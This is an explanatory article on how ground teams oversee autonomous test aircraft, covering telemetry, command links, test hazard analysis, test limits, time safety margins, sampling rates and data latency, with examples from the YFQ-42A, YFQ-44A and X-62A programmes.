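# Telemetry and ground-control oversight of autonomous test aircraft

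## What ground oversight of an autonomous test aircraft consists of

Ground oversight of an autonomous test aircraft means watching an experimental, software-flown aircraft from the ground and intervening when the flight becomes dangerous or stops yielding useful data. During flight, the aircraft radios down telemetry, which consists of measurements of its speed, height, attitude, structural loads and system health. Orders go up to the aircraft over the command link, and when the aircraft no longer receives that link, engineers call this state lost link. Engineers follow the telemetry from a control room, where they can speak to the crew or, if nobody is aboard, to the remote operator, who commands the aircraft from the ground.

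Most of this oversight comes from the testing of piloted aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base in California sets out its governing rules in *Test Control and Conduct* (2019), an instruction that covers both piloted and uncrewed aircraft but has only a few sentences specific to uncrewed ones. Demsher's *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (2025) still lists that edition among the wing's reference documents. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) sets out what US military range authorities should check before they let an experimental uncrewed aircraft fly. These criteria are advisory unless a range writes them into its local rules.

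Two uncrewed jets now make heavy demands on these arrangements. The YFQ-42A, from General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, from Anduril, are prototypes in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is meant to produce jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. They first flew in August and October 2025 respectively. By September 2026 the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In early December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that it had launched an air-to-air missile. According to an Edwards Air Force Base announcement, the makers lead the development tests, and the 412th Test Wing, the flight-test unit at Edwards, evaluates the jets independently. A company flight from another airfield may therefore follow somewhat different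 rules.

### One flight, from engine start to landing

Suppose a YFQ-44A flies a test at Edwards under the base's ordinary rules. Air Force crews flew the jet there in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes how they operated it but doesn't specify how much control-room support the flights had.

Much of the oversight happens before the engine starts. The test team writes test cards, which give the starting conditions for each manoeuvre, the tolerances at which to stop it, and the test limits. A test limit is a value set for one test, usually tighter than the aircraft's own limit. The range authority decides where the jet may fly and which other aircraft must stay out.

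The remote operator then uploads the mission plan from a ruggedised laptop and starts the automatic taxi and take-off routines. The mission is easy to stop at this stage. The operator can withhold the take-off order, and the test conductor, who speaks to the test crew and clears each test step, can make a no-go call. The test director, who ranks above the conductor and supervises the control room, can stop a single test point or the whole mission.

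Take-off and climb-out are among the phases in which the Range Commanders Council expects a higher risk of mishap. The flight control system holds the jet on its climb without anyone moving a stick. This system is the software and hardware that keep the aircraft stable and move its control surfaces. A chase aircraft may fly alongside, as two L-29 jets did in photographs in AVweb's *Anduril's YFQ-44A Takes First Flight*. The chase pilot clears the airspace, inspects the test aircraft between test points and helps in an emergency. The pilot may also notice damage that the onboard sensors don't measure.

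At the test altitude, mission autonomy software, a separate layer above the flight control system, takes over choosing where to fly and what to do. One example is Shield AI's Hivemind. In an account carried by MilitaryLeak (2026), Anduril said engineers from both companies integrated Hivemind with the YFQ-44A's flight control software and tested the two together in simulation before the first flight with it. The test conductor clears the aircraft from one test point to the next while engineers watch the telemetry, each responsible for one discipline.

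When a monitored value drifts towards its limit during a manoeuvre, any onboard safety limit can act first, because it needs no radio link or human reaction. An onboard safety limit is any automatic protection that overrides or disconnects the software flying the aircraft. Some designs use run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor supervises a complex controller and overrides it when needed. A human response takes longer, because an engineer must see the value and tell the test conductor, who calls the remote operator, who sends an order up the command link. An Edwards Air Force Base instruction also allows the remote pilot or the chase crew to take control for safety reasons without the control room's agreement. The chase crew could do this only if they carried equipment that commands the test aircraft, and the instruction does not describe any.

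If the command link fails, a "fly home" routine stored aboard should bring the aircraft back to its launch site or another safe area. The Range Commanders Council asks ranges to verify that this routine keeps the aircraft inside its assigned airspace. If the aircraft heads out of that airspace anyway, the range safety officer decides how to respond, and can use a flight termination system, which is separate equipment for ending a flight, to recover or destroy the aircraft. At Edwards, this officer answers directly to the wing commander and the chief of safety for protecting the public.

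On a normal day, none of this happens. The jet returns and lands itself on a single command, the operator runs the post-flight checks from the same laptop, and the team debriefs.

| Layer | What it can do | If the command link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control system | Keep the aircraft stable and on its path | Keeps working |
| Mission autonomy | Choose the path and the task | Can keep working, unless a fly-home routine replaces it |
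| Onboard safety limit | Override or disconnect the software in charge | Keeps working |
| Remote operator | Send new orders; on some aircraft, fly by hand | Loses all effect on the aircraft |
| Control room | Withhold clearance, call for a stop | Can watch and advise while telemetry lasts |
| Chase aircraft | Look, warn, clear airspace; take control if equipped | Can still look and report |
| Range authority | Close airspace, end the flight | Can still end the flight if the aircraft carries a separate termination system |

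### Seeing, judging, ordering and ending

Ground oversight consists of four functions: seeing what the aircraft is doing, judging whether it is acceptable, ordering a change if it is not, and, in the worst case, ending the flight. These functions rely on different equipment and often on different people, and an aircraft can have any of them without the others, though people tend to use "monitored" or "under control" as if the four always came together.

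A control-room display can show that a reading is outside its safe range, but an engineer has to judge what that means. SpaceNews described a test of two jets in close formation, monitored from a control room at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center on the Edwards base. When the aircraft moved out of a safe parameter, the information on a video screen turned red. An engineer who knows the system must then decide whether the formation should break up or the sensor is faulty. Edwards therefore expects the people who monitor a parameter to be competent to decide which parameters the test needs.

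Observation and judgement are also of limited use if controllers cannot command the aircraft. The Range Commanders Council uses the term "undirected flight" for an aircraft that stays in powered flight but does not respond to its operator. The control room may still receive telemetry from the aircraft and see its exact position on radar as it flies away.

The opposite case, an operator who can send commands but cannot monitor the aircraft, is easier to overlook. The Council lists loss of the aircraft's position data and loss of the control link as separate emergencies, and wants a procedure for each. An operator without position data can still command a turn, but has no good way of knowing what the aircraft is turning towards. At Edwards, a safety-of-flight parameter is a measurement that the team must monitor for the test to continue. If the team loses the ability to monitor any one of these,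 the test stops, even if the command link still works.

Ordering a change also differs from flying the aircraft. In October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the onboard software worked out the manoeuvres. Such a pilot can change the task, but if the software executes it badly, any further instruction still goes through that software.

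Ending the flight needs the least information and the most independence of any oversight function. A range safety officer with a termination system can end a flight without being able to steer the aircraft. Many aircraft can be steered from the ground but have no independent termination system, because the Council treats such a system as something to add where necessary and accepts other ways of containing a hazard. In tests of remotely piloted aircraft, Edwards bars the word "terminate" as a call to stop manoeuvring. Range officials use the same word for flight termination in weapons tests, and confusing the two meanings could lead to the loss of an aircraft, which is presumably the reason for the ban.

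### A pilot aboard, a ground station, or a person in the field

Who holds these functions depends above all on where the nearest human with a set of controls is.

In the X-62A, that human is aboard. The aircraft is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomy software, including software for simulated dogfights. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* described the arrangement at the time of the first such flights, in December 2022. A specially trained F-16 instructor pilot sits in the back as safety pilot, a job for which only three people were then qualified. Someone in the front seat loads the autonomy software from a tablet. The safety pilot can shut off the experimental systems at any moment, which returns the jet to ordinary F-16 flight controls. The jet also reverts automatically when the software breaks certain preset constraints,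 which is called a safety trip. People on the ground can add a great deal of observation and judgement, but the power to order a change does not depend on them. If the radio fails, the team loses data and advice, but the pilot can still fly home.

The CCA prototypes have nobody aboard, and their two makers began flight testing with different levels of autonomy. *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A from a ground station on its first flight, in what the company called a "crawl, walk, run" approach. General Atomics added autonomy later. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, February 2026) describes a four-hour mission in which operators engaged an autonomy mode, with one person controlling the jet from the ground. Anduril skipped the hand-flown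 stage. In *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025), a company executive says that all taxi and flight tests of the YFQ-44A had been semi-autonomous, with no operator at a stick and throttle. Janes quoted the same executive as saying that the operator is "on the loop" but not in it, and that Anduril did not design the aircraft for remote piloting.

This difference matters more than the press coverage suggests. The Edwards rule that a remote pilot "may take control" assumes the aircraft has controls to take. If it has a hand-flying mode, the operator can bypass a misbehaving mission autonomy and fly on the flight control system alone, for as long as the link holds. Otherwise, the operator can only choose another order from a menu, and the result depends on which software carries it out. It is unclear from public accounts of the YFQ-44A's first flight whether "return to base"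 runs on the mission autonomy under test or on simpler software beneath it.

A small drone's safety operator often stands in the field with the controls, within sight of the aircraft. At Edwards, this operator can take over without asking the control room, as a remote pilot can. Because the operator watches the drone itself, they can still follow it if a display freezes or telemetry drops out, and nobody has to relay a takeover instruction by voice. (The Range Commanders Council's glossary uses "observer" for a different role, someone who helps the pilot with collision avoidance and navigation.) However, the operator must stay close to the drone and can't detect an overheating motor or a corrupted position estimate until the drone starts to move oddly. Taking over also requires a working radio link, unlike the safety pilot's switch in the X-62A. Watching from the ground doesn't work for a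 jet that is out of sight within a minute or so of take-off, so the CCA prototypes rely on radio, a chase aircraft and whatever protections they carry.

### What the oversight is for

Oversight may protect people on the ground, the aircraft, or the validity of the test. An action that protects one of these can put another at risk, so it helps to know who is responsible for protecting each.

The range authority protects the public. The Range Commanders Council wants an uncrewed test to pose no more risk than a piloted one. It prefers to keep the hazard over unpopulated ground; where that is impossible, it sets a limit of less than one expected casualty per million flight hours. Its criteria also cover valuable property and collisions with other aircraft. Saving the prototype is secondary, so a range safety officer who destroys an errant jet over empty desert has done the job properly. At Edwards,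 the test pilot or remote operator is responsible for operating the aircraft safely and may stop the test for any safety-of-flight reason.

The test director and test conductor may stop a test point because its technical validity is in doubt, even if the aircraft is safe, and the engineers advise whether to repeat a point or go on. A flight at the wrong speed or with a failed sensor uses up range time and may put a false result into the record. Protecting the aircraft can also spoil a test, because a safety trip may disconnect the software just before the part of a manoeuvre that the engineers want to study. A team that sets very tight onboard limits will lose many test points this way and may then feel pressure to loosen the limits.

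All of this is harder when the aircraft's software makes its own decisions and changes often. The pilot of a prototype flies the manoeuvre on the test card and can explain over the radio what just happened, even if the wings and flight controls are new. Mission autonomy chooses its own manoeuvres, so the engineers may know which limits the aircraft must respect without knowing what path it will take, and an unexpected turn can be either a fault or a sound decision. If the controller was produced by machine learning, there may be no written rule to check the turn against. The X-62A flew two entirely different AI systems less than two hours apart on its first day of such tests, and the research director of the Air Force Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense that he could change the software at the aircraft and fly twice a day. One programme manager also reported "some differences" between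 flight and simulation, though no major problems. The Range Commanders Council measures a system's maturity by its test evidence and flight history, but some of that history stops applying with every new software version. How much still applies depends on what changed, and the team has to work that out before it can decide what to watch on the next flight.

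## Deciding what the ground must watch

A test team decides what to watch by working out what could go wrong. At Edwards Air Force Base, independent reviewers then check the hazards and precautions the team has identified before a commander approves the test. The base requires this safety review to set the level of test control, including how much real-time monitoring the test needs. The hazards should therefore determine whether the test has a control room and how many people work in it.

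### From a hazard to a number

The team describes each hazard in a test hazard analysis. According to Demsher, this document must give the mishap's severity and probability, its causes and effects, the controls, and the emergency steps if the hazard occurs anyway. Each control must address a particular cause or effect. Only hazards that the test creates or makes worse need an analysis, so a bird strike usually doesn't qualify. Hazards in the first tests of a new system, which include much of what a new autonomous jet does, need one because nobody has yet established how the system normally operates.

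Suppose the hazard is that a wing breaks in a hard turn. One cause could be mission autonomy commanding a tighter turn than the wing can withstand. The earliest measurable sign is rising strain at the wing root, so the team chooses a strain reading as its parameter. It then sets a test limit for that reading, writes down the action (ease the turn and roll level), and names the person who takes it. If the team can't specify both the action and the person, the reading does not control the hazard.

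Engineers need to understand a system to identify the earliest sign of a fault. When a hydraulic system leaks, the fluid level falls from the start, but the pressure can stay normal until most of the fluid is gone. An engineer who watches only the pressure will learn of the leak late.

Demsher also warns against writing that something "shall be monitored" without stating who does it, and asks authors to specify when and how often. The handbook sorts parameters into three classes:

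- The team must watch safety-of-flight parameters for the whole flight, including between test points.
- It must watch safety-of-test parameters against set limits while a test point is under way. The wing strain would probably belong here.
- It checks required-for-data parameters before each mission but usually need not send them to the ground live. If one fails, the team pauses until an engineer decides whether to go on.

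Adding more safety-of-flight parameters to the list doesn't necessarily make a test safer. The test stops if the ground can no longer monitor any one of them, so each addition creates another way for a broken sensor to end a flight.

Monitoring is a fairly weak control, because a person has to notice the problem in time. A team can sometimes redesign the test so that the hazard cannot arise, or fit a safety device such as a spin-recovery parachute. Demsher asks teams to make their controls as effective as practical, which means considering those options before giving someone another measurement to monitor.

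On company-led flights, the Air Force's analysis may cover very little of this. If the 412th Test Wing only takes part in a test and isn't responsible for damage to the aircraft, Demsher suggests a single hazard analysis, for a collision with Air Force property, personnel or outsiders. Whoever runs the test is then responsible for the controls that protect the aircraft. Anyone judging the monitoring of a CCA prototype on such a flight would also need the maker's hazard analysis.

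### Test limits and aircraft limits

Aircraft limits apply on every flight and normally come from the flight manual. If a prototype has no manual yet, the maker's operating limits apply instead, and these can change during the programme. Demsher advises safety reviewers to assume the least conservative version of these limits and to state which changes would require another review.

A test limit is usually tighter because the aircraft keeps changing while people react. The gap has to cover measurement error, the change during the response, and any overshoot after the correction begins:

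test limit = aircraft limit − measurement error − (rate of change × response time) − overshoot

In an invented example of a turn, the aircraft limit is 7 g, the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 g, the load rises by 1 g per second, the response takes 1.5 seconds, and the overshoot is 0.3 g. The test limit is then 7 − 0.1 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 5.1 g, which might rule out the manoeuvre the team wanted to study. An onboard safety limit that responds in a tenth of a second would allow 6.5 g.

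The U.S. Air Force's *Flight Test Operations Procedures* (2022) contains an example of this trade-off. Crews who fly structural-load profiles for training must stay within 90 percent of the aircraft's limits, but the F-22 may go to 100 percent because it has "robust limiters". This rule covers only training. A test meant to explore the edge of an aircraft's capability may have to reach the limit, which leaves little or no margin and makes the way the team approaches that limit very important.

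### Build-up, and software that changes mode

In a build-up, the team flies the mildest test points first and uses the data from each point to decide whether to clear the next, harder one. When the safety plan calls for a build-up, Edwards Air Force Base requires the control room to clear the aircraft from each point to the next. Each clearance depends on a forecast, because the team must stop if its analysis indicates that the next point may exceed a limit, even if every reading so far has been acceptable.

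Suppose wing strain reaches 40, 46 and 53 percent of its test limit at 300, 325 and 350 knots. The increases are 6 and 7 points, so the engineers might expect about 61 percent at 375 knots. If they measure 70 percent there, the wing is still well inside its limit, but their forecast was wrong and they should find out why before going faster. Demsher recommends taking smaller steps between test points where predictions are missing or doubtful, and documenting the criteria for continuing and for stopping.

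NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, also at Edwards, does a similar check between flights. NASA's *SCI 236 AGARDograph Part Two* describes technical briefings at which senior managers review the results of earlier flights, especially newly explored conditions and unexpected results.

All of this assumes that the aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly, so that what happened at 350 knots is a guide to 375. That is often reasonable for structures and aerodynamics. One exception is flutter, a vibration that can grow until it destroys a wing, but engineers can often tell when flutter is near because vibrations take longer to die away as the aircraft approaches it.

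Software that switches modes may give no such warning. For example, a flight control system might use one set of control settings below 360 knots and another above. The three points at 300, 325 and 350 knots all test the first set, but the second set is flying the aircraft at 375 knots. Smaller steps would help with a steep response, but they don't help much with a jump because one step must still cross 360 knots.

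Mission autonomy makes this harder because a switch may depend on the distance to another aircraft, the remaining fuel or a missing message. A team that gradually increases only speed during testing could cross one of these boundaries without knowing it exists.

When the switches are known, it is best to make each one a separate test point. The team can trigger the switch at a safe height and moderate speed, then repeat the build-up in the new mode. A learned controller may have no list of switches, but its output can still change sharply between similar situations. Simulation can search for these changes, although it will miss any that depend on something it models incorrectly. For these controllers, I would treat a clean build-up as evidence about the conditions flown, but much weaker evidence about the next step.

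### Test cards and signatures

The results of this planning go onto the test cards. Besides the starting conditions, test limits and stopping tolerances, Edwards Air Force Base requires the following, where applicable:

- the aircraft's configuration, with weight and balance
- the aircraft limits that are critical to the test point
- the flight test technique, with its spoken calls and responses
- the allowable data bands
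- the recovery procedure and its tolerances
- the settings of the data system
- the risk level, the go or no-go criteria and the card number

Data bands and stopping tolerances are easy to confuse. A team might accept data only within 5 knots of the planned speed but stop the manoeuvre only at 15 knots above it (both figures are invented). When the aircraft is between 5 and 15 knots too fast, the manoeuvre can continue safely, but the team can't use the data.

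The test conductor may adjust a test card in flight if the new conditions stay within the test and safety plans and the change involves no safety-of-flight parameter. The instruction's example is moving a test point up 5,000 feet to avoid cloud. That is harmless for many tests, but if the mission autonomy uses height in its decisions, the team may test different behaviour from what it planned.

The squadron commander approves low-risk cards, the operations group commander approves medium-risk ones, and the test wing commander approves high-risk ones. Demsher also lists an August 2024 memorandum on delegating high-risk approval, so someone else may now approve high-risk cards. Each approval is valid for 90 days, which is a long time for an aircraft like the X-62A, whose software can change twice in a day. The safety plan should list which software changes need a fresh review.

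The safety review board, a panel of independent reviewers, sets the overall risk level. The commander who will approve the test should normally stay away from the board's meeting to avoid influencing the assessment. Board members can recommend monitoring another parameter, but they cannot force the test team to add it to the plan. The commander can require it as a condition of approval.

### Dives and time safety margin

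Edwards adds further card requirements for any dive with less than eight seconds of time safety margin. The U.S. Air Force defines this margin as "the time in seconds to directly travel from the worst case probable vector" to "an unrecoverable condition". The vector is the aircraft's motion at the most dangerous moment of the manoeuvre, after allowing for the largest permitted errors in values such as dive angle, airspeed and roll rate. An unrecoverable condition is one from which the planned recovery would no longer miss the ground. The margin is therefore shorter than the time to impact. For a steady dive it is roughly:

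time safety margin = (height − height needed to recover) ÷ rate of descent

The Air Force adopted the measure after a test pilot, David Cooley, died in an F-22 in 2009. Gray (2016) explains in *Time Safety Margin* that the aircraft had too little height to recover from a supersonic dive, and that experienced testers had relied on intuitions formed on older fighters. One common rule of thumb allowed one degree of dive for every 100 feet of height. Gray applied it to vertical dives with a 5 g recovery. A small aerobatic aircraft at 180 knots would have 23 seconds to spare and a jet at Mach 0.9 would have 2.1 seconds, but a jet at Mach 1.6 would hit the ground.

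For a dive below the eight-second mark, the card must give the dive angle, bank angle, airspeed, load factor and altitude that define the worst case. It must also give the highest terrain in the area, unless the altitude is already measured from the ground, and any other manoeuvre tolerance in the safety package. The Air Force also requires teams to plan the recovery on no more than 90 percent of the aircraft's available performance or of its cleared g, whichever is less. Its wider precautions grow as the margin shrinks:

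| Time safety margin | Preparation | Who calls for recovery | Usual risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | No build-up required | Pilot | Low |
| 4 to 8 seconds | Build-up in flight | Pilot | Low |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | Simulator rehearsal and build-up in flight | Pilot, with one backup | Low to medium |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | Simulator rehearsal and build-up in flight | Pilot, with two backups; a countdown cue is desirable | Medium to high |
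| Under 1.5 seconds | Simulator rehearsal and build-up in flight | Pilot, with two backups and a countdown cue | High |

Gray attributes the boundaries at 4, 2.5 and 1.5 seconds to pilot reaction times, and cautions that the difference between 8.1 and 7.9 seconds probably doesn't matter. The original 2009 rules called for automatic recovery in the lowest band, but by 2016 the Air Force did not allow dives in that band at all. The table is probably too lenient for an uncrewed jet, because a remote operator needs some of the margin to get an order to the aircraft.

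The margin can also disappear quickly. Gray compares two dives at Mach 0.9, each planned with eight seconds to spare and each flown ten degrees too steep. The dive planned at 70 degrees still has 6.6 seconds, but the one planned at 5 degrees has only 1.4. A shallow descent that looks mild on a test card could therefore lose most of its margin if the autonomy software unexpectedly pushed the nose down slightly. If the dive is still steepening when recovery is due, each second of delay reduces the margin by more than a second.

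To calculate a worst case, the team must know the steepest dive the software can command. An onboard limit on dive angle would supply that figure. The team can also monitor dive angle from the ground, using what the U.S. Air Force calls dive angle gates. In the Air Force's example, the team aborts any dive steeper than 50 degrees at 10,000 feet. The limit drops to 20 degrees at 5,000 feet and 10 degrees at 2,500 feet. Those figures suit one type of aircraft, and each team has to work out its own.

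### A slow hazard and a fast one

The table below takes two hazards of an uncrewed jet through the whole chain. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Hazard | Cause | Earliest measurable sign | Parameter | Test limit | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fails from overheating | Damaged turbine | Exhaust temperature rises at constant thrust | Exhaust temperature; safety of flight | 850°C (aircraft limit 900°C) | Stop the test point, reduce thrust, return to base | Propulsion engineer alerts test conductor; remote operator sends the order |
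| Jet loses pitch control just after take-off | Control surface jams | Surface stops following its command | Surface position, commanded position and pitch rate; record all three | None that the ground can use in flight | None from the ground in time to save the jet | Nobody on the ground |

In the first row, suppose the temperature rises by half a degree per second. The engineer has 100 seconds between the test limit and the aircraft limit, which is enough to check a second sensor and speak to the test conductor. The action also depends on the operator having a suitable order to send. If the jet responds to "return to base" by flying home at high thrust, the action fails even though everyone responded correctly. Before the flight, the team should check how much thrust the jet uses after that order and how much the fly-home routine uses if the command link fails.

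In the second row, suppose the jet is 100 feet up, moving at 250 feet per second, when its path tips to ten degrees below the horizon. It is then descending at about 43 feet per second. A 2 g pull-out would use about 30 feet, leaving 70 feet, or 1.6 seconds, to begin it. The relay from engineer to remote operator to jet would have to fit into that time. If the surface is jammed, even a perfect response would not help, because the pull-out needs the control that the jet has lost.

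The useful precautions against this hazard are taken before take-off or built into the aircraft. The team can move every control surface before take-off and cancel the flight if one lags its command by more than, say, two degrees. The designers can provide a second surface or a backup control mode that takes over without waiting for the ground. The range authority can keep people out of the area beyond the runway. If the nose pitches up instead and the jet flies on out of control, the range safety officer may have time to act, but that is a different hazard and needs its own row.

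The second row omits "control room monitors pitch rate" because that precaution cannot work. Demsher has reviewers judge severity and probability with all the precautions in place, so listing it could make the test look safer than it is and send it to a more junior commander for approval. NASA's probability classes take the quality of the controls into account, which makes this mistake harder to make. A hazard whose controls have "significant limitations" counts as probable. The pitch readings are still worth recording because they may show investigators whether the surface jammed or the software gave it a bad command.

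## Getting flight data to the ground

A strain reading from a wing root passes through a long chain of equipment before an engineer sees it, and every stage can delay, lose or change it. After choosing a parameter and a test limit, a test team still has to check that the reading will arrive in time and that the number on the screen is right.

### From the sensor to the screen

Some flight data comes from sensors. A strain gauge on a wing, for example, stretches slightly with the metal, which changes the gauge's electrical resistance. Onboard equipment samples the resulting voltage, measuring it at fixed intervals, and stores each measurement as a binary number. Other data, such as the position the software has commanded for a control surface, already exists as numbers in the aircraft's computers.

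An encoder packs all these numbers into one stream of bits. The usual method gives each measurement a fixed place in a repeating block called a minor frame. The Range Commanders Council's *Pulse Code Modulation Standards* (2022) defines this method in detail. Every minor frame begins with a marker of 16 to 33 bits, which the ground equipment uses to find the start of the frame. The Council also recommends a counter that goes up by one with each frame, so that a missing frame leaves a gap in the count. A fast-changing measurement can have several places in each frame, while slow-changing ones, such as fuel temperature, can take turns in a single place over as many as 256 frames.

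A transmitter then puts the stream onto a radio signal. According to the Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Systems Radio Frequency Handbook* (2021), crewed aircraft, targets and drones commonly use 1435 to 1525 MHz, while missiles, spacecraft and other uncrewed vehicles commonly use 2200 to 2290 MHz. The lower band is close to GPS frequencies, and a telemetry transmitter can interfere with a GPS receiver on the same aircraft. On an autonomous jet, this could corrupt the position data that the software relies on. The team should test for this interference on the ground, with the transmitter running, before the first flight.

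At the range, a dish antenna follows the aircraft and a receiver recovers the bits. Software finds the frame markers, extracts each number and converts it to a physical unit, so a raw value of 2,048 might become 3.1 g. A display program then shows the result as a number, a dial or a moving graph, usually with a different layout for each engineering discipline.

All of this requires the aircraft and the range to use compatible equipment. US test ranges share a standard for this, IRIG 106, named after the Inter-Range Instrumentation Group. The Range Commanders Council published the October 2024 edition as *Telemetry Standards* (2024), and by mid-2025 it had issued a revision, *106-24R1 Telemetry Standards*, with changes to three chapters. IRIG 106 specifies the characteristics of transmitters and receivers, the layout of the data stream, the format of onboard recordings and the way networked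 telemetry systems exchange messages. It also specifies a format for the file that describes the stream, which the ground station needs to identify measurements such as airspeed in the data it receives.

The Council calls the standard a guide and does not claim that every range can support all of it. A project needs the range's agreement to use some of the more complex features, including streams faster than 10 megabits per second and layouts that change in flight. IRIG 106 also leaves the main safety choices to the project: what to measure, how often, and how old a reading may be when an engineer acts on it.

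### How often to sample

Suppose a gust or an abrupt control movement loads the wing for 50 milliseconds. The number of samples taken during the event depends on the sampling rate and, at low rates, on when the samples happen to fall. The last column below assumes that the load rises and falls as half a sine wave.

| Samples per second | Time between samples | Samples during the event | Worst error in the peak |
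|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 0 or 1 | The event doesn't appear at all |
| 50 | 20 ms | 2 or 3 | Reads about 19 percent low |
| 200 | 5 ms | 10 | Reads about 1 percent low |

At 10 samples per second, the team would miss half of these events completely. At 50, it would detect all of them but could record a 7 g load as 5.7 g. That accuracy may be enough to show that something happened, but not to decide whether the wing is still fit to fly.

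Slow sampling can also produce a false pattern. If a panel vibrates 45 times per second and the equipment samples it 50 times per second, the graph shows a gentle oscillation of 5 cycles per second. Engineers call this aliasing, and nothing on the ground can undo it. A filter ahead of the sampler prevents it by removing vibrations too fast for the sampling rate.

A numerical display that refreshes ten times a second hides most of the detail in a stream of 200 samples per second, so a graph, or a display that holds the highest recent value, is better for short events.

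Sampling everything quickly would solve these problems, but the radio link doesn't have room for that much data. A sensor that sends 200 16-bit readings per second uses 3,200 bits per second, so a 5-megabit-per-second stream could carry data from about 1,500 such sensors. A vibration sensor may need 5,000 samples per second, and about 60 of those sensors would fill the same stream. Radio spectrum is also getting scarcer. The Range Commanders Council noted in 2021 that only 30 of the original 80 MHz in one telemetry band remained available for aircraft.

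### What stays on the recorder

An onboard recorder can store much more data than the radio can send. The data-bus chapter of IRIG 106, for instance, was written partly to meet the need to record every message on a MIL-STD-1553 bus, a common network between the computers of military aircraft. Raw vibration data, high-resolution video and detailed logs from the autonomy software are also good candidates to record without transmitting.

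At Edwards, whether a parameter must be transmitted during flight depends largely on its class, as described earlier, because usually only required-for-data parameters can wait until the aircraft lands. The test team therefore makes this choice when it classifies its parameters, subject to the safety review. On a company-led flight, the maker presumably chooses, except for any data the range needs to protect the public.

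The one good reason to transmit data that nobody will watch is that the recorder may burn or sink if the jet crashes, leaving investigators with only what reached the ground. The stream should therefore include the pitch readings in the jammed-surface example and a short record of the autonomy software's mode and commands.

### A control room 2,800 kilometres away

The engineers don't have to be near the receiving antenna. Aronoff's *T-7A Distributed Test* describes how the US Air Force and its contractor tested the T-7A, a piloted jet trainer, from two control rooms at once. The aircraft flew from St Louis, Missouri, and a secure military network carried its data to a second control room at Edwards, 2,800 kilometres away. The test team's lead engineer told Aerospace Testing International in 2020 that, before this arrangement, engineers from Edwards had spent up to half their time in St Louis.

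The network connection could carry 100 megabits per second, and a mission needed only a fraction of that:

| Content | Megabits per second |
|---|---|
| Main telemetry stream | 5 |
| Backup telemetry stream | 5 |
| Aircraft radio and voice between the rooms | 1.5 |
| Video, two feeds of about 1 each | 2 |
| Total | 13.5 |

Two missions at once would have used about 27 megabits per second. Control rooms were scarcer than bandwidth, because each flight now needed two and other programmes used the same rooms.

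Most of the early difficulties came from small differences between the sites. The display program at Edwards could not load its files because the two sites had given their shared drives different names. Screens designed for wide monitors were unreadable on narrower ones, which the team discovered when it first checked the connection. The team rehearsed with a recorded flight before relying on the system for a live one. It also had to send new display files to Edwards before each mission and confirm that both rooms had the same versions. An outdated file is a safety risk because it can cause good data to be displayed as wrong values.

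The team planned to give the distant engineers responsibility for safety decisions gradually. The engineers would first only observe, then monitor data that the mission needed, then practise safety calls in staged scenarios, and finally make such calls during a flight. A company that wants to monitor an uncrewed jet from its headquarters could sensibly copy this sequence.

### How late the data arrive

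The T-7A team programmed its displays to compare when the aircraft sent a data packet with when the control room received it. Aronoff reports typical delays of 120 to 140 milliseconds at Edwards, including 40 to 80 from the network between the sites. When a repeater relayed the radio signal to St Louis, the delay rose to about 300 milliseconds in both rooms.

An independent safety review board accepted delays below 500 milliseconds for safety-of-flight calls in the first phase of testing. If the delay was longer, the display would alert the test conductor, who would pause the test. This threshold applied to a piloted trainer, and Aronoff expected that it might change for other kinds of test. An uncrewed jet would need a fresh calculation. In the earlier example of a turn in which the load rises by 1 g per second, a delay of 300 milliseconds lowers the test limit by 0.3 g unless the team has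 already counted it in the response time.

The measured delay starts when the aircraft sends the packet, so it also excludes the time a reading spends in a filter or waiting for its turn in the stream. A stream of 5 megabits per second with frames of 8,192 bits, the longest that IRIG 106 allows without special agreement, sends about 610 frames per second. A reading that appears in only one frame out of 256 therefore arrives about every 0.42 seconds. With a transmission delay of 0.14 seconds, the value on the screen can be 0.56 seconds old just before the next one replaces it, while the delay indicator still shows 0.14 seconds. The team should calculate the maximum age of each safety-of-flight parameter separately.

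Telemetry signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground station can lose them when the aircraft drops below the radio horizon. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) puts this horizon at typically 40 to 60 kilometres, but that fits only low flight. Over flat ground, with the receiving antenna near the surface, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, or 41 kilometres at a height of 100 metres and about 225 kilometres at 3,000 metres. A jet at medium altitude can therefore stay in contact across a large range, then lose contact when it descends.

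When the test aircraft is beyond the horizon, a second aircraft can relay its data, but this requires another crew, more fuel and more frequencies to coordinate. Agte and colleagues also consider two ways of sending radio signals over the horizon without a relay: scattering them off the lower atmosphere and bouncing short-wave signals off the upper atmosphere. Scattered signals lose so much power and fade so deeply that they are hard to use as the only safety link. The short-wave link varies with the time of day, the season and solar activity.

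Satellites are more promising. The table compares Agte and colleagues' satellite figures with the T-7A measurements, although the two kinds of evidence differ in strength.

| Route | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to a nearby control room | Roughly 40–100 ms | Inferred from the two T-7A figures below |
| The same, plus a 2,800 km ground network | 120–140 ms | Measured on T-7A flights |
| Added by the ground network alone | 40–80 ms | Measured on T-7A flights |
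| Through a telemetry repeater | About 300 ms | Measured on T-7A flights |
| Through a geostationary satellite | At least 240 ms | Calculated from the distance |
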